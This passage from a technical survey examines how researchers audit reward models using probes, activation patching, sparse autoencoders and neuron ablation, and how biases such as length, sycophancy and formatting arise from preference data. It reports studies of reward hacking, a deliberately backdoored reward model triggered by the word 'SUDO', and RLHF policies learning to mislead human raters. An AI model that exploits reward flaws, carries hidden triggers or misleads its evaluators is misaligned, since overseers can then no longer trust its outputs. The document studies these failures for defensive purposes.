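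Huo and colleagues interpret a short distance to the harmlessness centres as a sign that the score relies on harmlessness, but a response can resemble the harmlessness examples in topic or style while its score depends on something else. One of their variations also suggests that the labels hardly matter. It used a single cluster per quality, so the harmlessness centre was the average of all the harmful and harmless examples, yet it worked almost as well as using two clusters. The method is probably detecting responses unlike those in the labelled data, which a reward model is more likely to score wrongly. That is useful in training, but it does not show what the score depends on.

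### Do ArmoRM's labels mean what they say?

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM's 19 outputs, or heads, as linear probes on a frozen reward model. Each head is named after an attribute such as "helpfulness" or "verbosity", which should let an auditor see why a response scored well, but only if the head measures that attribute.

An independent researcher tested the heads on two sets of response pairs. For 800 pairs from Anthropic's preference dataset, the test was whether a head scored the chosen response higher. The other pairs came from HelpSteer2, a collection of responses that people had rated separately on five qualities, each on a five-point scale. In each of these pairs, the ratings differed by at least two points on one quality and by at most one point on the others. The test was whether the head for that one quality gave the higher score to the response people had rated higher on it.

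| Head | Agreement with the choice in Anthropic's data | Agreement with the rating in targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 43% | 67% |
| Correctness | 45% | 65% |
| Coherence | 47% | 67% |
| Complexity | 38% | 86% |
| Verbosity | 39% | 95% |

The low numbers in the first column are weak evidence about whether the heads match their labels. If people chose the less verbose response in most pairs, an accurate verbosity head would disagree with them most of the time. Many of Anthropic's comparisons also asked which response was less harmful, and in those the more helpful answer to a dangerous request should lose. The targeted pairs are a much better test. They show that the verbosity head measures verbosity and that the complexity head probably measures complexity, although only 35 pairs tested the complexity head. The evidence that the helpfulness, correctness and coherence heads match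 their labels is weaker.

A head can also fit its label without measuring anything different from another head. On Anthropic's data, the helpfulness and correctness scores had a rank correlation of 0.94, so an auditor could hardly tell from the scores which of the two qualities a response had. Yet the heads' weight vectors were close to perpendicular on average. Two probes can point in different directions and still give similar scores if the activations vary together along both directions, so comparing weight vectors can't replace comparing scores.

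### When a probe follows something else

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of examples. Fein and colleagues' hedged answers, for example, are always longer than the direct ones and always contain the word "I", so the hedging direction may partly represent length or the first person. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to probe for what language models learn from feedback, argues that such differences cancel out in a large and varied set of examples. This should be true of accidental differences, but more examples won't remove a difference that accompanies the property in every pair.

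Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how misleading this can be. They ran 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of mathematical reasoning through Llama 3.1 8B and trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations. Llama is a language model, and they used the rewards only to sort the texts, but the same problem can arise with a reward model.

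A small set of features seemed to separate good reasoning from bad. On a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct clusters and 0 means overlapping ones, the separation was 0.79 with these features and 0.005 with all the features. The researchers had picked the small set for how well it separated these same texts, so some of the difference was inevitable. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text had no features that separated the two groups.

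They then tried to tell the groups apart without using activations. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases ranked a good text above a bad one 83% of the time, or 75% on held-out texts. Three superficial cues did so 70% of the time: length, whether the reasoning section had a proper end, and whether the final answer was in a box. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the good texts and 69% of the bad ones.

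Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly detect whether a solution is complete. The three cues are the best evidence for this, but the result for these cues varied widely between parts of the data. The word counts are harder to interpret because the classifier did almost as well without the digits and answer-formatting words, and the remaining words could reflect the quality of the reasoning as well as its form. Still, the comparison shows that if a word counter can achieve much of the separation, good separation is not evidence of a feature for sound reasoning.

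Several checks can catch this kind of mistake:

- Compare the probe with always guessing the most common label, and with the same type of probe trained on randomly shuffled labels.
- Train a simple classifier on length, formatting and word counts. If it does as well as the probe, the activations may add nothing.
- Test the probe on examples that break the usual pattern, such as short hedged answers and long direct ones.
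- Apply the probe to pairs that differ in another cue. A length probe that responds just as strongly to flattery is not specific to length.

The last check matters especially for reward models. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that responses exploiting a reward model's preference for length occupy nearly the same region of its activations as responses exploiting its preference for agreement, and that a detector trained on either kind also detects the other.

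### Readable but unused

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the information is present. For example, at the final layer with w = (2, −1), moving an activation along the direction (1, 2) leaves the score unchanged, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. A probe along that direction could read a property perfectly even though the property contributed nothing to the score. A real reward model with 4,096 entries per activation has 4,095 independent directions that leave the score unchanged, again ignoring the final rescaling.

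Reward models seem to contain useful information that their scores leave out. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a reward model's final activations to separate good responses from ones that exploit the model's faults, even when both score highly.

At earlier layers, the angle between a probe and w doesn't show whether a property affects the reward, because later layers can turn a perpendicular direction towards w or discard an aligned one. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the property is irrelevant. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers tried three ways of reading the answer to a task from the activations of language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and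 model, all three failed, yet adding a vector to the activations still steered the model's output. An auditor relying on the probes alone would have wrongly concluded that those activations didn't matter.

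## Changing a reward model's activations to find what its score depends on

To test whether a reward model's score depends on the information a probe detects, researchers alter the activations while the model processes a response and measure how much the score changes. They can swap in activations from another response, or remove a component or feature.

### Swapping activations between two responses

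Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. With a preference pair, it works like this:

1. Run the reward model on the rejected response and save the output of every attention and feed-forward step.
2. Run it on the chosen response, but replace the output of one step with the saved version. Later layers then compute as usual from the altered activations.
3. Compare the resulting score with the chosen response's ordinary score.

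The researcher repeats this for each step. A model with 32 layers has 64 steps, and Nadaf reports that testing all of them takes about 30 minutes per pair on one A100 graphics processor.

If the score falls, the step's output was necessary for the high score. The reverse test copies a step's output from the run on the chosen response into the run on the rejected one. If the score rises, that output is sufficient to produce at least part of the preference.

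The two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose steps A and B both detect a correct answer, and the chosen response is correct while the rejected one is not:

| How the score uses A and B | Necessity test on A | Sufficiency test on A |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points if either step detects a correct answer | No change | Score rises by 4 |
| 4 points only if both steps do | Score falls by 4 | No change |

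A researcher who ran only one of these tests could miss a step that matters.

Ablation removes a component's output and needs no second response. The researcher sets the output to zero, or to its average over many responses.

A chosen and a rejected response usually differ in many ways, so swapping activations between them can't show which difference a step carries. Swapping between two versions of one response, one with a hedge and one without, is more informative about hedging. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) summarises earlier warnings that patching results depend on the texts, the size of the component and the measure of change. A successful patch is evidence that a component contributes causally under one set-up, but it doesn't fully explain how the model works.

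### Why contributions and swaps disagree

The contribution that a step makes to the score is much cheaper to calculate than the effect of swapping it. Nadaf tested whether one predicts the other by ranking all 64 steps on both measures and correlating the rankings:

| Preference pair | Skywork v0.2 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.26 | +0.13 |
| Safety | −0.07 | +0.08 |
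| Average | −0.26 | −0.03 |

Each of the six correlations comes from a single preference pair, so they show that the measures can disagree but not how often. The results also depend on the type of correlation. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary correlation, which gives more weight to extreme values, is +0.42.

Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy. Suppose one step adds 5 points to the score, and a later step would add the same 5 points only if the first had not. If a researcher swaps out the first step, the later one adds the points instead and the score stays the same. Conversely, swapping out an early step that adds nothing to the score directly can change the score a lot, because many later steps need the information it supplies.

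But redundancy can't explain why swapping Skywork's last feed-forward step on the helpfulness pair hardly changed the score, as described earlier. No later layer can compensate, so swapping this step at the final token should change the score by roughly the 5.6 points it contributed, apart from the effect of the final rescaling.

A likelier cause is how the software handles responses of different lengths. It copies activations position by position from the start and stops where the shorter text ends. If the chosen response is longer, its final token keeps its original activation. In the last layer, only the final token affects the score, so the swap doesn't change it. Swaps in early layers still affect the score because later attention steps carry the altered activations to the final token. The software could therefore produce large effects in early layers and tiny ones in late layers, even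 in a network with no redundancy. Repeating the comparison with a swap at the final token alone would show how much of the mismatch remains.

### Sparse autoencoders

Swapping a whole step changes thousands of numbers at once, so it can't isolate a cue such as hedging. Changing a single entry of an activation doesn't usually help either, because one entry tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues applied to embeddings, offers a different set of units. It splits an activation x into features from a large learned dictionary:

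z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z holds the strength of each feature, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The sum x̂ should be close to x. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vector b to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the K strongest features.

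Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The activation (4, 3) equals 4 times the first feature plus 3 times the second, and also equals 5 times the third. The penalty is 7λ for the two-feature description and 5λ for the one-feature description, so training favours the one-feature description. To ablate the third feature, a researcher subtracts 5 × (0.8, 0.6) from the activation and runs the rest of the model.

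This training does not refer to rewards or to concepts that people would recognise. Researchers name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most, so the names are guesses. The reconstruction also leaves out part of the activation, which no feature covers.

### Features in a GPT-J reward model

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this method to a reward model built on GPT-J, an open language model with several billion parameters. They trained autoencoders with 32,000 features each on six of its layers. They then selected the 2,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference dataset with the largest gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses.

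Ablating every feature separately would have taken a lot of compute, so Riggs and Brinkmann began with an approximation called attribution patching. It estimates the effect of removing a feature by multiplying the feature's strength by the slope of the score in that feature's direction. One backward pass gives these slopes for every feature. The estimate is wrong if the slope changes as the feature is removed, so they averaged the slope over four points between the feature's full strength and its removal. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) examines the errors of this approximation and proposes a correction. Riggs and Brinkmann used attribution patching only to pick 300 of the 32,000 features, which they then ablated one by one. This took about a hundredth of the compute needed to ablate them all.

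They checked the most interesting features by writing their own test responses:

| Cue | Effect on the score | Result of ablating related features |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Below an irrelevant fact about Paris | Score rose, but part of the gap remained |
| Invented web addresses | Also below an irrelevant fact about Paris | Gap remained after removing five features |
| Repeating an earlier answer | Lower | Gap shrank, mostly for exact repeats |
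| "Thank you. No problem!" added to a correct answer | Higher | Gain disappeared completely in only two test responses |
| Conceding that the user is right | Higher | Score fell, but not all the way |

In one response from the dataset, removing the "I don't know" feature raised the score from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected response in the same pair did not activate the feature, and its score stayed the same. The "No problem" feature was active only after a "Thank you". Adding both phrases to "France's capital is Paris" raised the score without improving the answer. Conceding an error also raised the score on questions about the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. The researchers could not exploit some other features, including ones for film titles and famous names.

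Ablating the features usually closed only part of the score gap, which suggests that they were not the whole mechanism. Several features can represent one cue. For repetition, a second feature responded to punctuation after repeated text, and the web addresses activated separate features for "https", slashes and ".com". Other layers may also represent the cue. The test responses also differed in other ways, and punctuation affected the scores in the "I don't know" test.

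The examples may also make the reward model look worse than it was, because Riggs and Brinkmann chose the features they found interesting. They note that many others looked aligned with helpfulness, such as features for correct grammar and staying on topic.

### Objections to the GPT-J study

Readers of the study asked whether preference learning is really this superficial. In reply, one person blamed the weak base model and predicted that a reward model for ChatGPT would not have the same faults.

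The training data were also noisy. A commenter, nostalgebraist, counted the pairs in which only one response contained a given phrase:

| Phrase | Only in the preferred response | Only in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| https:// | 199 | 940 |
| I don't know | 165 | 230 |

Raters rejected the response with the web address in 83% of these pairs, so their ratings support penalising it. The evidence against "I don't know" is much weaker. A reward model that scored responses only by whether they contained this phrase would minimise its loss by subtracting 0.33 points when they did. Removing the feature changed the score of the response above by 1.2 points, more than three times as much, although the researchers had looked at responses where the effect was largest.

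Nostalgebraist also pointed out that the penalties must be wrong for hundreds of training pairs, and suggested checking whether other features outweighed them in those pairs. The reward model might judge ordinary responses sensibly and fail only on strange ones. Riggs agreed that this probably explains the "Thank you. No problem!" result, since the assistant in the training data doesn't thank itself. That weakness still matters once developers train a policy against the score.

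Another commenter asked whether the autoencoders were necessary, since a researcher could read high-scoring responses, notice that they often contain thanks, and test the idea by adding thanks to other responses. Riggs replied that features can suggest hypotheses and reveal accidental side effects of an edit, such as a missing full stop in a shortened response. This is a reasonable argument for using both methods, but the study did not compare them, and all five cues in the table are easy to notice in the text.

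Later work found superficial features in stronger reward models too. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identified formatting features in six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B by comparing responses with and without Markdown. Removing ten of them raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the hard part of a benchmark designed to test for style bias. Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, but the researchers searched only layers 0 to 9 because their autoencoders reconstructed later activations poorly. Later layers may therefore also represent formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) looks for individual neurons whose activity rises or falls with a cue.

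### Features for safety

Sparse autoencoders can also identify features that developers want a reward model to use. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs concerning safety. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations three-quarters of the way up each model, and gave each feature a contrast score:

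s = (h₊ − h₋) / (h₊ + h₋ + C)

Here h₊ and h₋ are the feature's total strength over all chosen and all rejected responses, and the constant C stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the safety relevance of the features with the largest contrasts and gave 32 of them the top rating.

To test the features, the researchers changed the training data instead of the activations. They ranked the pairs by how strongly these features separated the chosen response from the rejected one, reversed the labels of the top pairs and trained new reward models. Reversing 5% of the labels had these effects on the smaller model:

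| Which labels they reversed | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random pairs | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Pairs chosen by score gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Pairs chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing only 0.5% of the labels, on about 500 pairs selected using the features, lowered the safety score to 83.1. Removing the 4% of pairs that ranked lowest on the features raised it to 94.2.

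The features clearly help find the pairs that teach safety. But the experiment doesn't show that a trained model's score depends on them, because nobody altered them in one. Their names are also uncertain. GPT-4o described the top feature as content that engages in or promotes harm, yet it was more active in the chosen, safer responses. The feature may respond to any discussion of harm, including a refusal that explains what is wrong with a request.

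Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the dependence explicit by building a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. Their model, SARM, has an autoencoder halfway up a Llama 3 network and discards the layers above it. The score is

r = Σ zᵢwᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight that training on preference pairs gives to feature i. For any response, a researcher can read off exactly how many points each feature added.

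In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of a single safety feature by a constant. The scores of good answers to safety questions rose, while the scores of other responses, including bad answers to safety questions, hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues describe this as causal control. The rise follows from the formula, since a larger weight must change the score wherever the feature is active. The stability of the other scores is more informative, because it suggests that the feature is specific to good answers.

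This transparency did not reduce accuracy. The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork v0.2, which was trained on the same 80,000 pairs. Initializing the autoencoder with random weights instead of trained ones reduced the score to 68.4.

A feature's weight doesn't show whether the feature is a shallow heuristic. For example, GPT-4o named one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations", but the published examples that activate it include both advice never to ask for sensitive information by email and a stock closing line inviting further questions. If the feature responds mainly to polite closings, SARM is rewarding a familiar style and the feature's name is misleading. Adding the closing line to unrelated answers could test this.

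### Neurons shared by helpfulness and harmlessness

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied individual neurons, the single numbers that a layer computes. They trained 54 small reward models, based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, each on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, the harmlessness part, or both. They then zeroed the 10% of neurons in each model that had the highest average activation on its training data.

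Ablating these neurons lowered the harmlessness models' accuracy on harmlessness tests by an average of 12 points, and the helpfulness models' accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7. It also raised the helpfulness models' accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 5 points. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons support one goal and inhibit the other.

The individual results suggest a simpler explanation. XSTest contains some questions that a chatbot should refuse and others that only sound dangerous:

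| Reward model | Type of question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Should refuse | 98.7% | 71.2% |
| Harmlessness | Should answer | 5.8% | 32.8% |
| Helpfulness | Should refuse | 11.5% | 27.5% |
| Helpfulness | Should answer | 91.4% | 70.1% |

Before ablation, the harmlessness models nearly always preferred refusals and the helpfulness models nearly always preferred answers. After ablation, all four results were closer to the 50% expected from guessing. General damage to a model would also move its results toward 50%, raising accuracy wherever the model had been systematically wrong. The scores of chosen and rejected responses also moved closer to zero, which fits general damage.

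The helpfulness and harmlessness models shared about 50% of their selected neurons, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. But both models started from the same base model, and some neurons may be highly active on any text. Comparing the shared neurons with the base model's most active neurons would show how much of the overlap comes from preference training.

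In the models trained on both goals, ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Ablating the neurons specific to one goal lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The shared set was about twice as large as either specific set, but this probably explains only part of the difference.

The researchers also copied activations from the single-goal models into the combined ones. They recorded +1 when the helpfulness and harmlessness activations changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 when they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 when neither had an effect. For the shared neurons, the average on harmlessness tests was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. This is better evidence of conflict than the ablations, because general damage should change accuracy in the same direction with both sets of activations. But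 the average on helpfulness tests was only −0.04, so the conflict was clear only for harmlessness.

### Edits that reverse a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines what happens inside a reward model when a small change makes it prefer the worse response. The study covers two Skywork-V2 models, the safety-trained Beaver-7B and a model that its developers had deliberately poisoned with bad training data. The researchers started with pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and reversed its preference in one of three ways:

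- GPT-4o reworded the parts of the responses to which the score was most sensitive, until the ranking changed.
- The researchers added a warning that the better response might be harmful or misleading, and a sentence calling the worse one helpful and safe.
- For the poisoned model, they added the trigger word "SUDO" to the prompt.

The added sentences are a questionable test, because a response that warns readers not to trust it is arguably worse.

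A classifier then used activations from layer 12 to distinguish the altered pairs from the originals. For reworded safety responses in Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, its accuracy was 51% with the raw activations and 95% with autoencoder features. The researchers conclude that the autoencoder separates stable from unstable features. Both versions average over all the tokens in a response, but part of the advantage may come from the autoencoder picking out features at each token before averaging. A feature that activates strongly on a few words may then show up more clearly than it would in an average of raw activations.

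The researchers also identified the features that became most active after the changes and suppressed them. On the safety data, this restored the following shares of the reversed preferences:

| Reward model | Rewording | Added sentences | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 29.5% | 25.2% | |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 4B | 44.0% | 60.5% | |
| Beaver-7B | 25.5% | 39.3% | |
| Poisoned model | 35.4% | 50.4% | 95.1% |

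The planted trigger seems to work through a small set of features, since suppressing those features removed almost all of its effect. Sensitivity to wording appears either to be spread across more features or to depend on features that the method didn't find. Auditors who can find a planted heuristic may therefore still miss heuristics that a model learned by itself.

Suppressing the features linked to rewording also lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83% to about 60%, so at least some of those features were evidently useful for ordinary judgments.

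### Activations the model would never produce

Any change to the activations can create a combination that no real text would produce. Suppose one feature represents bullet points and another represents a list, and the two are always active together. Ablating only the first leaves the list feature active without the bullet feature, a combination the later layers never processed in training. The score may change because the model relies on bullets or because the combination is unfamiliar to those layers.

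Nadaf's largest effect may be an example. Swapping Skywork's first feed-forward step changed the score by 30 points, almost five times the average gap between chosen and rejected responses in helpfulness pairs (6.4 points). If the swap had only replaced the chosen response's qualities with those of the rejected one, the score should not have moved much further than that gap. But the method matches tokens by position, so it can combine one word's activation with information about an unrelated word.

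Setting neurons to zero carries a similar risk, especially for highly active neurons, because zero is furthest from their normal values. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average is often gentler, but Tanwar and Atanasova found that results varied more between models with this method, so they used zero. Setting random neurons to zero is an imperfect control for this risk, because the change is smaller when a neuron is less active. A fairer control would change the activations by the same total amount in random directions.

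Nadaf's library includes a check for unusual activations. It records the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of a component's activations on ordinary responses, then measures how far a patched activation a lies from them:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

The library flags an activation if D is above 2. It treats the flag as serious if the patch also changes the score by at least a tenth of the original gap. A threshold of 2 makes sense for a single number, but D grows with the number of entries in the activation. For normally distributed activations with 4,096 entries, a typical D is √4096, or 64, so the default would flag almost every ordinary activation. Researchers can set a better threshold by measuring D on ordinary responses that they did not use to estimate μ and Σ.

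Even an activation that passes this check may combine features in a way that real text never does. Editing the text avoids this problem because the reward model computes all the activations from the edited text. If ablating a hedging feature raises the scores of hedged answers by two points, deleting the hedges from the text should raise them by a similar amount. A much smaller rise would suggest that the ablation affected something besides hedging.

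## Tracing heuristics to the preference data and the base model

Changing a reward model's activations can show which features its score depends on, but not why the model learned to use them. The model can copy a bias from its raters, develop a new one in training, or inherit one from its base model, and better raters won't remove an inherited bias.

### How much raters reward agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues made an early case that the raters are partly responsible. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that a rater chose a response. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter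 reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response won. But no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. The analysis didn't separate agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong.

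*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made that distinction. A language model judged whether each user claim was valid, then graded the responses from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). The researchers applied this method to Anthropic's data, votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), and Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons by annotators in five countries.

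| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Both agree equally | Preferred response agrees less | Wins for the more agreeable response, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

A reward model whose only input was which response agreed more would minimise its loss by scoring that response about 0.36 points higher on the first two datasets and 0.10 points higher on the third, Community Alignment. These differences are small, and part of each is legitimate because it reflects agreement with valid factual claims. For those claims, the preferred response was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 14 to 15 percentage points in the first two datasets and 4 percentage points in Community Alignment.

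Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. Chatbot Arena is a partial exception. When its users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the same gap was 23.4 points, larger than for valid factual claims. It was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

The researchers suggest that the rating procedure explains some of these differences. Chatbot Arena's voters pick whichever response they like, while Community Alignment's annotators take part in a study of diverse values. Community Alignment's responses also all come from a single language model, which may explain why so many pairs tie on agreement, though not why the remaining pairs split almost evenly. None of these comparisons used edited responses, so a more agreeable response may also have won for another reason, such as complying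 with a request that the other refused.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters. They also recommend checking the data separately for valid and invalid claims, then reweighting it so that training does not reward agreeing with users when they are wrong.

### Raters who cannot check the answer

Raters may also choose a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated one and asked for a comment. The responses were a short correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive response that agreed with the user.

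The reward model used for Claude 2 preferred the persuasive but false response to the short correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the researchers had used another Anthropic reward model to pick the persuasive response from 4,096 attempts, and the short correction gave no details. The explained correction is a fairer comparison. The reward model usually preferred it to the persuasive response, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the persuasive response 45% of the time.

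Crowd-workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's belief, so people who held the misconception themselves might have done worse.

The reward model contained at least some of the relevant knowledge. When the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthful answers, the same reward model selected more truthful responses.

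Training a policy can make the raters' task harder. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared how often people misjudged a language model's outputs before and after RLHF:

| Task | Human error rate before RLHF | Human error rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Question answering, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

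People approved of more outputs after training, but the outputs were not necessarily more correct. Developers who collect new comparisons from such a policy could therefore train the next reward model on the raters' new mistakes. Adding similar raters would make the labels more consistent but would not correct mistakes that most of them share. Giving raters time and tools is more promising, since annotators who could search the web and run code improved Liu and colleagues' reward model much more than annotators who saw only the text.

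### What a reward model memorises

Even with perfect raters, a reward model could learn the wrong lesson from their choices. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied this using counterfactual memorisation, which measures how much a model's prediction for a pair improves when that pair is in the training data:

memorisation = average P(rater's choice) with the pair in training − average P(rater's choice) with the pair held out

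Here P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model gives to the response the rater chose. Suppose raters chose a long answer in one pair and a one-word answer in another:

| Chosen response | P with the pair in training | P with the pair held out | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| One-word answer | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The model predicts the first choice from what it learned on other pairs. It predicts the second correctly only after training on that pair, which suggests that its general rule would favor the opposite choice.

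To estimate both averages, the researchers trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of each dataset. They included each pair in 20 subsets and left it out of the other five, keeping all the pairs from one user together. They used 137,000 pairs from Community Alignment and 57,900 from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated responses from 21 language models. Automatic classifiers labelled every response for 84 features, including complexity, emotions, politeness, sycophancy and compliance with the request. A small network then predicted each pair's memorisation from the differences between its two responses and from information about the users and models.

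Verhoeven and colleagues' first finding is that the reward models memorised pairs in which people strongly preferred one response. Training on such a pair made the models much better at predicting people's choice, but a strong preference hardly made held-out pairs easier to predict. The researchers call this a misallocation because a good reward model would predict obvious choices from general rules and memorise only the difficult ones.

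That interpretation is debatable. If the models did little better on held-out pairs with strong preferences, those pairs were obvious to people but not to the models, which may have had no general rule to apply. In PRISM, the training objective also took preference strength into account, so the objective itself caused some of the extra learning on these pairs. The Community Alignment result does not have this problem, because the researchers estimated preference strength from other users' choices and did not include it in the objective.

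They also found that the reward models had memorised traces of how the datasets were made. In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models weren't given this information but could infer it from the writing. They favoured responses from the language models that people generally preferred, and did badly on held-out pairs where a user had rejected the usual favourite. In training, they learned many of these exceptions individually. Favouring the style of a generally preferred model helps predict users' choices within PRISM, but elsewhere it may reward imitation of that style.

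In Community Alignment, the models did much worse on held-out choices by users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users came from a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics between them and the other users, and attributed the result to how they were recruited. But education and recruitment wave almost coincide, so these users may have different preferences that the models could not predict from other users' choices.

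The clearest evidence of shallow heuristics concerns length and compliance. The reward models correctly predicted held-out choices of longer, more complex responses and of responses that did what the user asked, but they had to memorise many choices of brief responses and refusals. On unfamiliar pairs, they favoured longer, more complex and more compliant responses.

By contrast, the sycophancy features mattered little overall, and the models did worse on held-out pairs when only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question. The models seem to have underestimated how much people liked such responses on these datasets.

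The study used a small base model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and trained it for three passes through the data, although its accuracy on held-out data was best after one. Extra passes encourage memorisation, so a model that developers meant to use would probably memorise less. A smaller version of the experiment with a three-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results. The estimates are noisy because there were only five held-out runs per pair, and the links between features and memorisation are only correlations.

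The results suggest changes to the preference data. Developers can take both responses in a pair from the same language model, as Community Alignment does, so that differences in style between models can't predict the choice. They can also add pairs in which the better response is brief or a refusal. To see whether these changes worked, they would need to test the reward model on users and language models that weren't in its training data.

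### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Collecting more comparisons may not fix these failures, and Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) show mathematically why in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They analyse direct preference optimisation with a simplified policy, but the loss has the same form as that of a reward model when only the reward head is trained.

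Take a reward model that measures two things, quality and one cue. For each pair, subtract the rejected response's values from the chosen response's. Let μ_q and μ_c be the average differences in quality and in the cue, a and d the averages of their squares, and b the average of their product. When the score gaps are small, the weight that training gives to the cue is

weight = 2(aμ_c − bμ_q) / (ad − b²)

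The cue can affect the weight in two ways. If chosen responses have more of the cue on average, μ_c is positive and pushes the weight up. If the cue varies together with quality, b is not zero, and some of the weight meant for quality shifts to or from the cue. Setting a = d = 1 and μ_q = 0.3 gives these results:

| Average cue difference μ_c | Association with quality b | Weight on the cue |
|---|---|---|
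| 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 |

The number of pairs does not appear in the formula. More pairs make the estimates of the averages more precise, but the weight converges to the same value. To change that value, developers have to change the kind of pairs they collect.

In the last row the two effects cancel. Moya and colleagues prove that the weight is "generically" nonzero, which allows such exceptions. In one important exception, raters follow the Bradley-Terry model using quality alone and the reward model measures quality perfectly, so the effects cancel exactly and the cue gets no weight. Real reward models measure quality imperfectly, so a cue can still get some weight, as length did in the earlier example.

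After training a small neural network, the researchers reversed the association between the cues and quality. Accuracy fell to about 25% and stayed there as they increased the training data from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues address this by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in the cue, and picking the "chosen" response in each pair at random. They don't change the training loss.

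Randomly labelling ties penalises any difference between the scores of the two responses. Suppose the reward model scores the longer response in a tie two points higher, which gives it a 0.88 probability of being preferred. If the random label also favours the longer response, the gradient widens the gap with a magnitude of only 0.12. If the label favours the shorter response, the gradient narrows the gap with a magnitude of 0.88. On average, training therefore narrows the gap until the two scores are equal. This has little effect on the weight on quality, since the responses do not differ in quality.

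In the simplified model, the remaining weight on the cues is at most this fraction of the original:

fraction = (1 − t) / (1 − t + tk)

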